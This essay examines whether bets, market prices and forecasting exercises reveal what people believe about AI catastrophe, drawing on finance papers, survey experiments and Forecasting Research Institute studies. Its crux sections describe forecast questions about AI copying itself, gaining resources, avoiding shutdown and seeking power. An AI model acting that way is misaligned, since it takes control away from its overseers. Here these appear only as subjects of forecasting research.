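Cowen wants people worried about AI risk to bet against the stock market. In *Mistakes in financial economics*, an August 2026 post on Marginal Revolution, he quoted the science writer Tom Chivers, who expected AI to boost the economy enormously but saw some risk that it would kill everyone. Chivers therefore thought that betting on a fall in share prices would be a terrible idea if AI boosted the economy and pointless if it killed everyone. Cowen replied that Chivers could hold shares and also buy put options, which pay off when prices fall and are cheap if they pay only after a very large fall. He suggested spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on them. In many or most bad scenarios, Cowen argued, a period of great alarm would let the owner cash in well before everyone died.

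In Marginal Revolution's *Adding to the barrel of finance fallacies* (2026), he asked people who expect no such period why they held their view so strongly if none of the coming evidence would persuade anyone else. He also asked how they could know about the end now if it would be so sudden and hidden. This is again the demand for near-term predictions, with share prices as the test. He admitted that their position is internally consistent, though he found it absurd.

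Cowen's proposal suits some people who worry about AI risk better than others. Someone who expects a sudden loss of control, as Yudkowsky did, has no reason to expect a crash first. It is harder to explain why people who expect years of worsening accidents wouldn't bet on a crash. But even they may think that AI companies will earn huge profits until very late, so that prices keep rising as the danger grows. The options are also costly. If someone sees a 2% chance each year of an AI scare that crashes the market while the exchanges still work, the options have to pay about 50 times their price in a crash to break even on average. Someone who can't say whether the crash will come in 4 years or 20 has to keep buying them.

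The commentator Matthew Yglesias replied differently, saying that the investment advice he had heard from people worried about AI was mostly optimistic, such as buying shares in Nvidia. Some of them recommended options that pay off if the market rises sharply. *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* (Yglesias, 2026) argues that for an investor, the opposite of their view is that AI is a bubble. They expect AI to become extremely powerful, with extinction as one possible result.

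This explains why so few of them bet against the market, but Cowen still has a fair point. He won't count shares as evidence of belief, because their owner can be completely wrong about AI and still earn a normal return. Buying Nvidia early suggests that a person foresaw AI progress, but an enthusiast who thought AI perfectly safe would have bought the same shares as someone who feared it. Yglesias himself finds it "a little embarrassing" that the two views are so hard to tell apart.

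### What interest rates might reveal

Another approach is to look at what the whole market expects rather than what particular people buy. In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in a forum post that the best place to look is the real interest rate on very long loans. They developed the argument in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). People have less reason to save for later if they expect AI to make them much richer or to kill them, so in either case borrowers must offer higher interest to attract their money.

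A standard approximation shows how large the effect could be:

r = ρ + h + γg.

Here ρ is people's impatience, h is the yearly risk of extinction, g is the expected growth in consumption, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If everyone in the market saw a 50% chance of extinction within ten years, h would be about 7%, which would raise real interest rates by about 7 percentage points. If everyone instead expected growth of 10% a year rather than 2%, and γ was 1, rates would be 8 points higher. A very high rate would therefore suggest that investors expected extinction or very fast growth, but it would not show which.

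Interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low in 2023. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or the market was badly wrong. If the market was wrong, they said, people who knew better could profit by borrowing while rates were low. Share prices are harder to interpret, according to *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, partly because a company can earn large profits from transformative AI only if that AI is safe.

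Critics objected that well-informed investors would not push rates up even if they expected AI soon. If she is right about AI, an investor who bets on higher rates will end up either dead or already so rich that the profit hardly matters. She could still benefit if other investors came to share her view early enough, but she may doubt that they will. Someone convinced that the world would end in a week would probably take time off to be with her family instead of trading bonds. This is a serious objection to treating low rates as proof that informed people aren't worried. It applies less to ordinary savers, who could raise rates by saving less, as Soares does, though a great many of them would have to do so.

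Others doubt the link between growth and interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". In some models, for example, growth brings new kinds of goods, which give people a reason to keep saving. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025), however, gives another reason for rates to rise. In its model, AI takes over human work, and each household's share of the AI workforce depends on its wealth when that happens. This raises interest rates substantially before the AI arrives. In another model, which Maresca published a year later, AI can speed up growth and lower interest rates.

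### How bond markets react to new models

The newest tests look at what happens to interest rates when AI companies release new models. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi 2025, revised July 2026) studied the yields, or interest rates, on US government bonds around 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields should rise if faster AI progress makes investors expect either extinction or an economic boom. Instead they fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point on some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

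Andrews and Farboodi also checked whether forecasters on Metaculus moved their expected date for AGI around each release. The date moved earlier around 17 releases and later around 13. Yields fell clearly around the 17 and showed no significant change around the 13, which suggests investors were reacting to AI progress and not to unrelated news.

Investors' conclusions are much less clear. In the simplest model, the average release would have lowered investors' estimate of the yearly probability of an extreme outcome, either extinction or an age of unlimited plenty, by about 0.1 percentage points. Over 30 releases this adds up to 2.9 points, so investors would have had to start with an estimate of at least 2.9% a year and lower it steadily as AI improved, which is hard to believe. Yields could also have fallen because investors lowered their forecasts of growth.

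The relative prices of ordinary and inflation-protected government bonds also count against extinction as the whole explanation. Both kinds of bond would be worthless after extinction, so a change in that risk alone should not change the ratio of their prices. But the ratio did change around the releases, at least for long-term bonds. Andrews and Farboodi discuss several other explanations, including that AI profits may go mostly to wealthy people, who save more and buy bonds, and that faster growth may make the US government more likely to repay its debts.

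A wider sample makes the result look weaker. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) examined 47 models, including 23 open ones, which anyone can download and modify. Yields fell by about a tenth of a percentage point around the release of closed models but rose by about the same amount around open ones, and the overall effect was close to zero. Forecasts of AGI had moved in much the same way around both kinds of release, so yields should have done so too if investors were mainly worried about how soon superhuman AI would arrive. Björkegren suggests that investors may care more about who will profit from AI, or how it will spread through the economy.

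## Does putting money at stake make stated beliefs more honest or more accurate?

People who favour betting often make two claims at once. In *The Silence of the Bets* (Bet On It), for example, Caplan defends the idea that bets are a very good way to learn what people really think and to find out who is right. But a bet can reveal what someone thinks without making that belief more accurate. Suppose Ann privately gives an event a 30% chance but tells her followers 10%, while the best estimate from the evidence is 60%. A bet that gets her to say 30% makes her more honest but no better informed. To make her belief more accurate, the bet would have to change it, for instance by getting her to study the question.

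A test of private insight needs honesty first, because if Ann doesn't believe her forecast, its score doesn't measure her insight. It is less clear whether the test should also make her more accurate. If the money leads her to do a week of research, her score will reflect that research as well as any insight she already had.

### The case for betting

Hanson (1990), in *Could Gambling Save Science*, complained that academics are rewarded mainly for telling a good story, not for being right. He proposed markets in which anyone could bet on scientific disputes, and the odds would be the public measure of opinion. One of his examples was Alfred Wegener, who published his theory of continental drift in 1915 and died an outcast in 1930, decades before geologists took it seriously. In such a market, Wegener could have bet a small sum at odds implying at least a 20% chance that geologists would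 eventually vindicate him. Opponents who called the theory impossible would have had to bet against him or let his odds stand.

Hanson also described a real case that resembles a test of private insight. Piers Corbyn, a London astrophysicist, had an unusual theory of long-term weather cycles that academics ignored. Corbyn began betting against the bookmaker William Hill, which took its odds from the British weather service, and over six months won 80% of about 25 bets a month. Hanson put the chance of doing this by luck at between one in 200 and one in 10²⁰, depending on how independent the bets were. The range is wide because one warm month can settle many weather bets at once. Even if the chance was one in 200, the record is fairly good evidence that Corbyn knew something the odds left out, although Hanson was more likely to hear about a bettor who won than one who lost.

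The best-known slogan for this position is the title of the economist Alex Tabarrok's Marginal Revolution post *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit* (2012). That year the election forecaster Nate Silver, whose models favoured Barack Obama, offered a critic a bet, and the public editor of the *New York Times*, which published Silver's work, called the offer a bad idea. Tabarrok replied that a bet costs a bullshitter more than it costs anyone else, so "the willingness to bet signals honest belief". He added that Silver should have been willing to take either side at the odds his model implied, between 3 and 4 to 1. Tabarrok suggested that the newspaper bet part of Silver's salary at those odds, pick his side at random, and tell him which side it was only after the election.

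Picking Silver's side of the bet at random would remove any financial reason for him to want Obama to win, but it would also remove most of the reward for accuracy. Suppose a contract pays $1 if Obama wins, Silver believes the chance is p, and the newspaper trades one contract for him at his stated price q. He expects to gain p − q as the buyer and q − p as the seller, so his average gain is zero whatever price he states. His choice of q affects only the variance of his gain, which equals his expected Brier score and is smallest when q = p. Silver would therefore have a financial reason to be honest only if he disliked risk. The incentive is much stronger if his critics choose the side, because they may pick the one on which he expects to lose, and only stating q = p rules out an expected loss on both sides.

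Cowen objected that expecting scholars to bet on their views would be a tax on ideas. In Bet On It's *What Does the Betting Norm Tax?*, Caplan partly agreed, but concluded that the norm would tax only people who think out loud and refuse to back down when listeners offer constructive criticism. Hanson similarly wanted people to "put up or shut up" when they insisted that something was true, but not when they offered an interesting idea to think about. By that standard, someone who says AI will almost certainly kill everyone, or that the danger is absurd, should expect a challenge to bet, but someone with a half-formed hunch should not.

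### Small payments and partisan answers

Some of the most direct evidence on honesty comes from American political surveys. Supporters of the president's party tend to describe the economy as healthier than its opponents do, even when asked about a published statistic. They may believe their answers, or they may be giving them to show support for their party.

Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, tested whether paying people for correct answers reduces partisan bias, using two national surveys during George W. Bush's presidency. Each survey asked five factual questions, on topics such as the unemployment rate and the federal debt, with a time limit to discourage people from looking up the answers. In 2004, a randomly chosen group earned $1 for each correct answer. In 2008, a third of respondents earned $2 for each correct answer, and another third got no money but read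 a message stressing that accuracy was important to the researchers. Bias was measured as the percentage of answers that erred in favour of the respondent's own party minus the percentage that erred against it. Over the two surveys, payment cut this bias from 11.5 points to 6.1.

Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, ran two similar experiments and measured the gap between the two parties' average answers as a percentage of the answer scale. The table's figures for these experiments come from *Expressive Survey Responding* (2022), a critical review of this research.

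| Experiment | Reward for correct answers | Partisan gap without reward | Partisan gap with reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior and colleagues, 2004 survey | $1 each | 12.9 | 8.1 |
| Prior and colleagues, 2008 survey | $2 each | 9.9 | 3.8 |
| Bullock and colleagues, first experiment | entries in a draw for a $200 gift certificate | 11.8 | 5.3 |
| Bullock and colleagues, second experiment | payments of varying size | 14.5 | 5.8 |

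In the second experiment, Bullock and colleagues also paid some people for answering "don't know". Those people chose it nearly half the time, and the gap fell to 2.8. Part of that fall is automatic, because the researchers counted "don't know" as the middle of the scale. Still, the result suggests that many partisans were guessing in their party's favour rather than hiding a right answer they knew.

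Money may not be necessary to reduce bias. In the 2008 survey, the unpaid appeal reduced bias to 3.4 points, about as low as the $2 payments did, although a similar appeal had no significant effect in the first experiment by Bullock and colleagues.

The appeal also shows that answers can become more honest without becoming more accurate. The share of correct answers about the economy barely changed, from 33.2% without the appeal to 33.5% with it. Partisan bias fell because people made fewer errors that flattered their own party and more that made it look bad. Payment improved accuracy a little more, raising the share of correct answers from 32.3% to 36.5% over both surveys.

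### How much of the gap is insincere?

*Expressive Survey Responding* disputes the conclusion that partisans mostly don't mean what they say. The partisan gaps in these experiments were small even without payment, and few of the questions covered issues the parties were fighting over. On strongly partisan issues, payments have narrowed the gaps much less, and sometimes not at all. In the 2008 survey, mentioning President Bush in the questions cut the effect of the incentives by about half, although Prior and colleagues could not rule out chance as the explanation.

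Peterson and Iyengar (2021), in *Partisan Gaps in Political Information and Information‐Seeking Behavior*, asked about more contentious subjects, including climate change and voter fraud, and let people search for information before answering. Paying people for correct answers narrowed the partisan gap by only about a third, even though they could look up the facts.

The review also argues that people often hold factual beliefs as replaceable justifications for an existing loyalty, so someone who gives up one belief under pressure can adopt another that supports the same side. If beliefs about AI work the same way, a bet might get a committed sceptic or pessimist to state an honest forecast about next year's models without changing their larger view.

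These experiments asked about facts that someone already knew. Rholes and Wabitsch (2026), in *When Talk Isn't Cheap*, paid people for forecasts, so their study is closer to bets about AI. They asked Americans to predict inflation over the next year, in September 2024 and again in March 2025, with about 1,000 people each time. Everyone received $2 at the start. A year later, some received a fixed $4, and others received up to $10 depending on their accuracy.

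Without a reward for accuracy, inflation forecasts changed with the party in the White House. Between the two surveys, Democrats' expected inflation rose from 1.7% to 11.6%, while Republicans' fell from 6% to -2%. Rewarding accuracy shrank the difference between the two parties' spreads of forecasts by about 70%. Much of the remaining difference came from people who were pessimistic about the economy and people whose party was out of power.

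Rholes and Wabitsch conclude that most of the disagreement was cheap talk, meaning that people said things they didn't believe. The numbers are consistent with this, but people who expect a reward may also think harder before they answer, and we can't tell from the size of the gap alone whether they answered more honestly or more carefully. The study does show that a few dollars payable a year later can change what people say about the future, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to use small, delayed bets on AI.

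### Does money make forecasts more accurate?

The paid forecasts in the inflation study were also closer to those of professional forecasters. This is only indirect evidence of accuracy, since professionals can be wrong. But Rholes and Wabitsch were building on an earlier experiment by Drobot and colleagues, in which similar rewards substantially reduced forecast errors. Most people in these surveys had probably given inflation little thought. People who have spent years arguing about AI already have plenty of reasons to think about it, so a payment may improve their accuracy less.

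Larger sums do not necessarily help either. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, gave 1,236 university students in Nairobi problems that commonly lead people into errors, such as ignoring background frequencies or staying too close to an irrelevant number. Students worked for nothing, for ordinary laboratory payments, or for a hundred times as much, which came to more than a month's income. With the highest stakes, they spent about 40% longer on the problems but did only slightly better or no better. They evidently cared about the money, but it did not help them notice their mistakes.

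Barnett and Besiroglu's bet on AI milestones partly fits this pattern. They had real money at risk, but Barnett did not read the mathematics problems in one of their benchmarks until after AI scores on it had jumped. Reading them would have taken him an afternoon. So stakes of a few hundred or a few thousand dollars do not even guarantee the extra effort that the Nairobi students made.

Supporters of betting could answer that markets work differently from individuals, because people who know little can stay out and those who know more can bet more and correct the price. Hanson relied on this argument, and in 1990 he suspected that a version played for "bragging rights" would offer weaker incentives than one played for money.

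*Prediction Markets* (Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues, 2004) tested whether trading with real money makes predictions more accurate. It compared prices for 208 American football games in the 2003 season on TradeSports, where people traded with real money, and NewsFutures, where they traded with play money. The two markets were about equally accurate, and in each the favourite won roughly two thirds of the time. One possible reason is that traders can become rich in play money only by having been right before, whereas anyone with a large salary can bring real money to a market. Football is an easy case, though, because fans follow it closely for pleasure and learn every week whether they were right.

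*Are Markets More Accurate Than Polls?* (Dana, Atanasov and colleagues, 2019) examines whether trading improves on simply asking people what they believe. Participants traded on geopolitical events and, before each trade, stated how likely they thought the event was. The researchers combined these stated probabilities using methods tested in earlier work. The combined figure was at least as accurate as the market price, and using both together was more accurate than using the price alone. The traders' stated probabilities therefore contained information that the market price did not reflect.

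This is good news for people who will state a probability about AI but will not bet. The result has two limits, however. These participants were also trading, so they had good reason to think about their answers. The result also concerns an average over many people, which can be accurate even when most of them are not. A listener who wants to know whether a particular person has an insight still has to judge that person's own forecasts.

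### How stakes can distort a forecast

Paying people for accuracy can also lead them to report something other than what they believe. The simplest cause is risk aversion. Suppose Ann will receive $100 minus $100 times her Brier score, and she believes an event is 80% likely. Reporting 80% gives her the highest average payment, but only $36 if the event doesn't happen. Reporting a lower figure makes the two possible payments more equal. If four times as much money is worth only twice as much to Ann, and she considers this payment apart from the rest of her wealth, her best report is about 74%, which would lead an observer to underestimate her confidence.

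Economists try to remove the effect of risk attitudes by paying in lottery tickets. A better score gives Ann a higher chance of winning a fixed prize. Since she can only win or not win, her attitude to risk should in theory no longer matter. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) tested this method in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, using problems with known probabilities so that the researchers could recognise false reports. People who received full information about the payment rule made more false reports than people who did not, and the errors tended to lie toward the middle of the scale. When people were offered a direct choice among the payments that the rule could produce, most did not choose the one that is best in theory.

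A rule can therefore reward honesty in theory and still mislead the people who use it. In practice, it is better to tell forecasters, truthfully, that honest answers pay best, without making them work through the formula. This is harder in a public bet on AI, because both sides negotiate the terms themselves and have good reason to study them.

Hedging causes larger distortions when the event changes what money is worth. Hanson noticed in 1990 that even people who expected new technology to make everyone "too rich to care about money" would rarely bet on it. Suppose Ann gives this a 50% chance and thinks an extra dollar would be worth a fifth as much to her in that rich future. The most she should pay for a contract that returns $1 if it happens is

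(0.5 × 0.2)/(0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.17,

or 17 cents. Anyone who read her price as a probability would think she considered the event unlikely.

The opposite happens to someone AI would make poorer. Suppose a translator thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will soon destroy the market for translation, and that an extra dollar would then be worth three times as much to her. As insurance, she should pay up to (0.3 × 3)/(0.3 × 3 + 0.7), or 56 cents, for a contract that pays $1 if this happens. Someone who took that price as her probability would think she was much more confident in AI progress than she is.

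Bettors can also offset one bet with another. Marginal Revolution's *Bets and Beliefs* describes how a bettor called Noah arranged his wagers so that he could not lose, which meant they revealed nothing about his beliefs. Tabarrok replied that offsetting a bet is usually difficult, because many bets between two people have no close equivalent elsewhere. He is right about a bet on Caplan's exams, which nobody else is likely to offer. Bets on whether AI will boost the economy are easier to offset, since people can trade shares in AI companies.

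A bet can also bias a person's later judgement. Someone who has publicly bet that AI will stall, for example, has a new reason to find fault with each impressive result. Hanson accepted that people with a stake in one answer tend to resist evidence against it, though he thought academics already had that problem.

### What a few hundred dollars can buy in an argument about AI

The sums in AI bets are small next to the other things at stake. Suppose Ann earns $100 minus $100 times her Brier score, as before, and she now believes an event is 30% likely but says 10%. On average, the lie costs her $100 × (0.3 − 0.1)², or $4. Rholes and Wabitsch assumed that people value a dollar due in a year at 80 cents today. At that rate, if the payment comes in five years, the $4 is worth about $1.30 today.

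If saying 10% wins Ann $1,000 worth of goodwill from her employer or her readers, the payment would have to rise from $100 to about $76,000 to make honesty more profitable. Few people will offer that much for one forecast. Smaller exaggerations cost her even less, because the cost grows with the square of the exaggeration. With the $100 payment, shading a forecast by five points costs an average of 25 cents, before any allowance for delay.

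Payments of a dollar or two worked in the survey experiments because respondents had little to lose by answering honestly. A Republican would not be fired for admitting in a private survey that unemployment had risen. But an AI researcher who publicly gives a high probability of catastrophe may upset an employer, and a well-known pessimist who gives a low one may disappoint supporters or donors. Their motives for misstating their beliefs resemble the partisans' but are much stronger, and a $500 bet may do little to offset them.

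Public bets can even reward exaggeration. A commentator who privately sees a 40% chance of winning an even-money bet of $500 expects to lose $100 by taking it. That expected loss discourages insincere claims, but it is also a low price for publicity for someone who makes a living from confident opinions. William Hill accepted Corbyn's weather bets for the publicity, and tired of the arrangement only after repeated losses. Dourado, in *Some points on betting*, agrees with Cowen that part of the reward for betting is pride, though he counts the pleasure it gives people like Caplan as a point in its favour.

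Pride can also help, because people who bet publicly do not want to look foolish. Christiano and Yudkowsky staked no money on the Olympiad, yet Christiano studied old contests and doubled his estimate before they settled the terms. Barnett and Besiroglu risked money and did less research. Two cases prove little, but like the football markets, they suggest that a visible score can motivate people about as well as money.

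Hanson's answer to people who dislike risk relied more on reputation than on money. He found it hard to imagine that opinionated people could not afford to risk "even $10 a year" so that others could score them. If their real fear was a low score, he wrote, perhaps they should not act so opinionated. For AI, this seems a better argument than the tax on bullshit, because years of small bets would produce dated forecasts that other people could check, even though ten dollars will not make anyone honest about the end of the world.

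## Do people who disagree about AI catastrophe disagree about the next few years?

Yudkowsky and Christiano, who were both worried about AI, looked for bets with each other. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, has organised the same kind of search between people worried about AI and sceptics.

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months forecasting threats to humanity, with rewards for accuracy and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts (*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*). The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views.

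The two groups often disagreed much less about the near future. For example, experts expected an AI to win Olympiad gold in 2030, and superforecasters expected 2035. Some readers suspected the superforecasters had never properly absorbed the arguments about AI, so in 2023 the institute brought together a smaller group and gave them more time.

### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes this second project, and a version appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025). The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1%. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, had recommended many of them.

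The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other camp. They summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes that would resolve by 2030. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

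After eight weeks, the median sceptic's estimate had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's had fallen from 25% to 20%. Little of this small convergence came from the discussions. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them gave the policy response to AI risk as their reason. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments and the public were starting to react.

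Simple misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result. In a final survey, each camp listed the other's best arguments, and the lists mostly matched what the other camp had written for itself. But the sceptics' list left out the concerned camp's argument that humanity survives only if many things go right, as a reader pointed out in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study. That argument is close to the centre of the concerned view, so the sceptics may have understood the individual arguments better than the outlook behind them.

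Rosenberg and colleagues accept that understanding an argument deeply may take more than being able to summarise it. They also ask how much of the disagreement comes from "difficult-to-articulate worldviews", which is close to saying that each camp relies partly on private insight. Ngo had similarly been able to follow Yudkowsky's argument without finding it compelling.

People also hold on to their beliefs in disputes outside AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had worked on projects with their intellectual opponents. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave answers that fit neither category.

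### How much is a question worth?

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. To rank the best of them, Rosenberg and colleagues used two measures.

The first is value of information, which is how much a forecaster expects her log score on the main question to improve once she learns the answer to a smaller one. In an example adapted from the study, Ann gives catastrophe a 20% chance. She also sees a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will show that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. If that happens, she will raise her estimate of catastrophe to 28%. If it doesn't, she has to lower her estimate to 15.7%, because the two estimates, weighted by how likely she thinks each outcome is, must average to her current 20%.

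Her expected log score on catastrophe today is

0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.8 ln 0.8 = −0.500.

Once she knows what happened by 2030, it will be, on average,

0.35 × (0.28 ln 0.28 + 0.72 ln 0.72) + 0.65 × (0.157 ln 0.157 + 0.843 ln 0.843) = −0.490.

The question is therefore worth 0.010 to her. Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would be worth 0.500, so the question provides about 2% of the most she could learn. The questions that ranked highest among the concerned were about this informative.

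A firm sceptic should expect future evidence to change her estimate even less. If she puts the risk at 0.1%, she cannot consistently believe there is more than a 10% chance that future evidence will raise her estimate to 1% or higher. If she did, her estimate today would have to be above 0.1%.

The second measure, value of discrimination, is how much closer two people should expect their views to be after the question resolves, and it is negative if they should expect to be further apart. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated it for all 121 pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant.

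### The best crux

The question that did most to bring the camps together was about METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. It asked whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could make effective plans to copy themselves, acquire resources, and avoid being shut down outside a controlled setting. These are the answers of the median pair, to whom the study gave the aliases Blake and Yael:

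| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that evaluators reach this conclusion | 15.0% | 31.5% | |
| Risk of catastrophe today | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Risk if they reach it | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Rosenberg and colleagues weighted the two outcomes by combining the pair's probabilities into a single figure of 22%. Using a measure based on log scores, they calculated that resolving the question would close about 5% of the disagreement on average, or 1.2 of the 22.7 points. Averaging the two gaps in ordinary percentage points gives a similar result, a reduction of about one point.

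Blake and Yael would still disagree after the question was answered. If evaluators find the dangerous abilities by 2030, Yael will become much more worried and Blake hardly more, so the gap between them will grow to 30 points. The gap will shrink only if evaluators don't find them by then and Yael becomes slightly less worried.

Yael doesn't expect her estimate to fall on average, since her two possible estimates, weighted by her own 31.5% probability of the finding, average out to her current 22.9%. The expected gap narrows only because the calculation uses 22% instead of 31.5%. The question helps because Blake and Yael disagree about how likely the finding is. If they gave it the same probability, they could not expect its answer to bring them closer. Likewise, two people who agree about everything that will happen by 2030 have no reason to expect those years to settle their argument.

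The 5% figure is also for a single question. Several surprising events together might close more of the gap, but Rosenberg and colleagues didn't ask how people would react to that. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement also objected to the question's wording, because one reading of the criteria would require work that takes a team of human engineers if the model was built to run on specialised hardware.

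### Which questions moved which camp

Each camp would learn most from hearing that people like themselves had changed their minds. For the sceptics, the most informative question was whether, in 2030, the median superforecaster would put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more. For the concerned, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Christiano and Ngo, would halve their estimates of the risk. If they did, the median concerned estimate would fall to 6%, but the median sceptic's estimate would not change.

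Rosenberg and colleagues offer a more generous explanation for this than tribal loyalty. If people whose reasoning you trust change their minds, they have probably seen something that would persuade you too. You have less reason to expect that of people whose reasoning already seems wrong to you.

The other leading questions also differed between the camps. The sceptics looked for real harm or danger, such as an AI that swings an election on its own, or a developer that shuts down an expensive system because it has been seeking power. They also cared about new lethal technologies, because many doubted that anything could kill everyone. The concerned camp gave more weight to theory. If experts they trusted agreed on a solution in principle to the problem of aligning AI with human values, their median estimate would fall to 2%, while the sceptics' would not change.

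The table shows the median answers to some of the questions. Before the study, the median risk estimate was 25% among the concerned and 0.10% among the sceptics. Each figure is a separate median, so the numbers in a row don't represent one person's beliefs and may not be consistent with each other.

| Event by 2030 | Chance: concerned | Chance: sceptics | Risk if it happens: concerned | Risk if it happens: sceptics |
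|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
| Three of five alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction risk at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1% |
| Two major powers are formally at war for a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% | 0.20% |
| The US requires testing of AI systems before release | 80% | 10% | 21% | 0.10% |
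| AI reliably writes 10,000 lines of bug-free code | 65% | 70% | 25% | 0.12% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 25% | 10% | 25% | 0.10% |

The two camps do disagree about the next few years, sometimes sharply. If the US passes a law requiring tests before release by 2030, that would favour the concerned as forecasters by 8 to 1, and if it doesn't, that would favour the sceptics by 4.5 to 1. This question would be a good test of who understands the politics of AI, but it had no value of information for the median person in either camp, and neither camp thinks the answer is much evidence about whether AI will kill everyone.

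The question about evaluators shows the same thing less starkly. If evaluators find the dangerous abilities, the concerned will have given that result 25 times the probability the sceptics did, but the median sceptic will still put the risk at only 1%. That should discourage anyone who hopes to win the larger argument by winning near-term bets. However, 1% would be a tenfold increase, and several sceptics said they already regarded a 1% risk as high.

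### Why growth and new abilities mattered so little

Economic growth of 4% a year would not have changed the median member's view of AI risk in either camp, although people who argue about AI often treat growth as the obvious test. Many participants saw no clear connection between growth and the danger. Others pointed out that the US had grown this fast in the late 1990s, so such growth would not be very surprising.

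Much faster growth didn't work as a test either, because participants disagreed about what it would mean for the risk. The median concerned participant gave a 43% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. The median sceptic gave 2%, and every sceptic's forecast was lower than every concerned participant's. But ten of the 22 participants said such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight said less likely, and four saw no effect. Some thought it would show that AI was becoming dangerously powerful. Others thought that an AI able to produce so much wealth without disaster must be fairly easy to control.

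Capability milestones were weak for a different reason. Both camps already expected AI to write long, bug-free programs, so seeing it happen could do little to bring them together. The milestones that helped hinted at a loss of control. After the question about evaluators, one of the better ones was whether the computing power needed for a leading benchmark score would fall a hundredfold within a month. Both camps suspected that this could happen only if AI was improving itself.

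Some questions probably failed because of how the organisers phrased them. Both camps thought it mattered whether AI systems tend to seek power and resources regardless of their final goals. But when the organisers asked whether four peer-reviewed papers would demonstrate this tendency, one participant called the forecast "essentially meaningless" because the answer depended so much on who was judging.

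The conditional estimates were also unstable. One question was about two AI disasters by 2030, the second much larger than the first. After ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said that such disasters would raise the risk of catastrophe to 37%. When participants spent about an hour on a version of the question, the median was 17%, below their starting estimate, and individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. Each camp also had only 11 people, so most questions could have ranked differently with another sample. When Rosenberg and colleagues checked for this, only a few questions held up well, including those about superforecasters and alignment researchers.

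Most of the disagreement lay further in the future. The two camps gave similar odds that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically important kinds of mental work by 2100, with medians of 88% for the concerned and 90% for the sceptics. But the median year in which they expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 for the concerned and 2450 for the sceptics. Asked about a wider range of disasters over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population or widespread misery, the concerned gave a 40% chance and the sceptics 30%.

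### The tournament's first results

Most of the questions in the 2023 study will not resolve until 2030, but some from the 2022 tournament already have. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the 38 questions, out of 172, that had known outcomes by mid-2025. These questions covered AI, climate technology, and nuclear and biological weapons.

Both groups underestimated AI, but the superforecasters underestimated it more. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened. QuALITY is a test of reading long passages. The last column is my own comparison of the two probabilities as a Bayes factor.

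| AI outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Bayes factor favouring the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

The four questions clearly weren't independent, because all four depended on how quickly language models improved. Treated as independent, they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, but treated as a single question, they favour them by only between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. The experts didn't predict these outcomes well either, giving them an average probability of about a quarter.

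The superforecasters were more accurate than the experts on the climate questions. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts had also expected faster progress than the superforecasters on AI, where they turned out to be more accurate. If specialists tend to expect a lot from new technology, that would explain both results without any special insight into AI.

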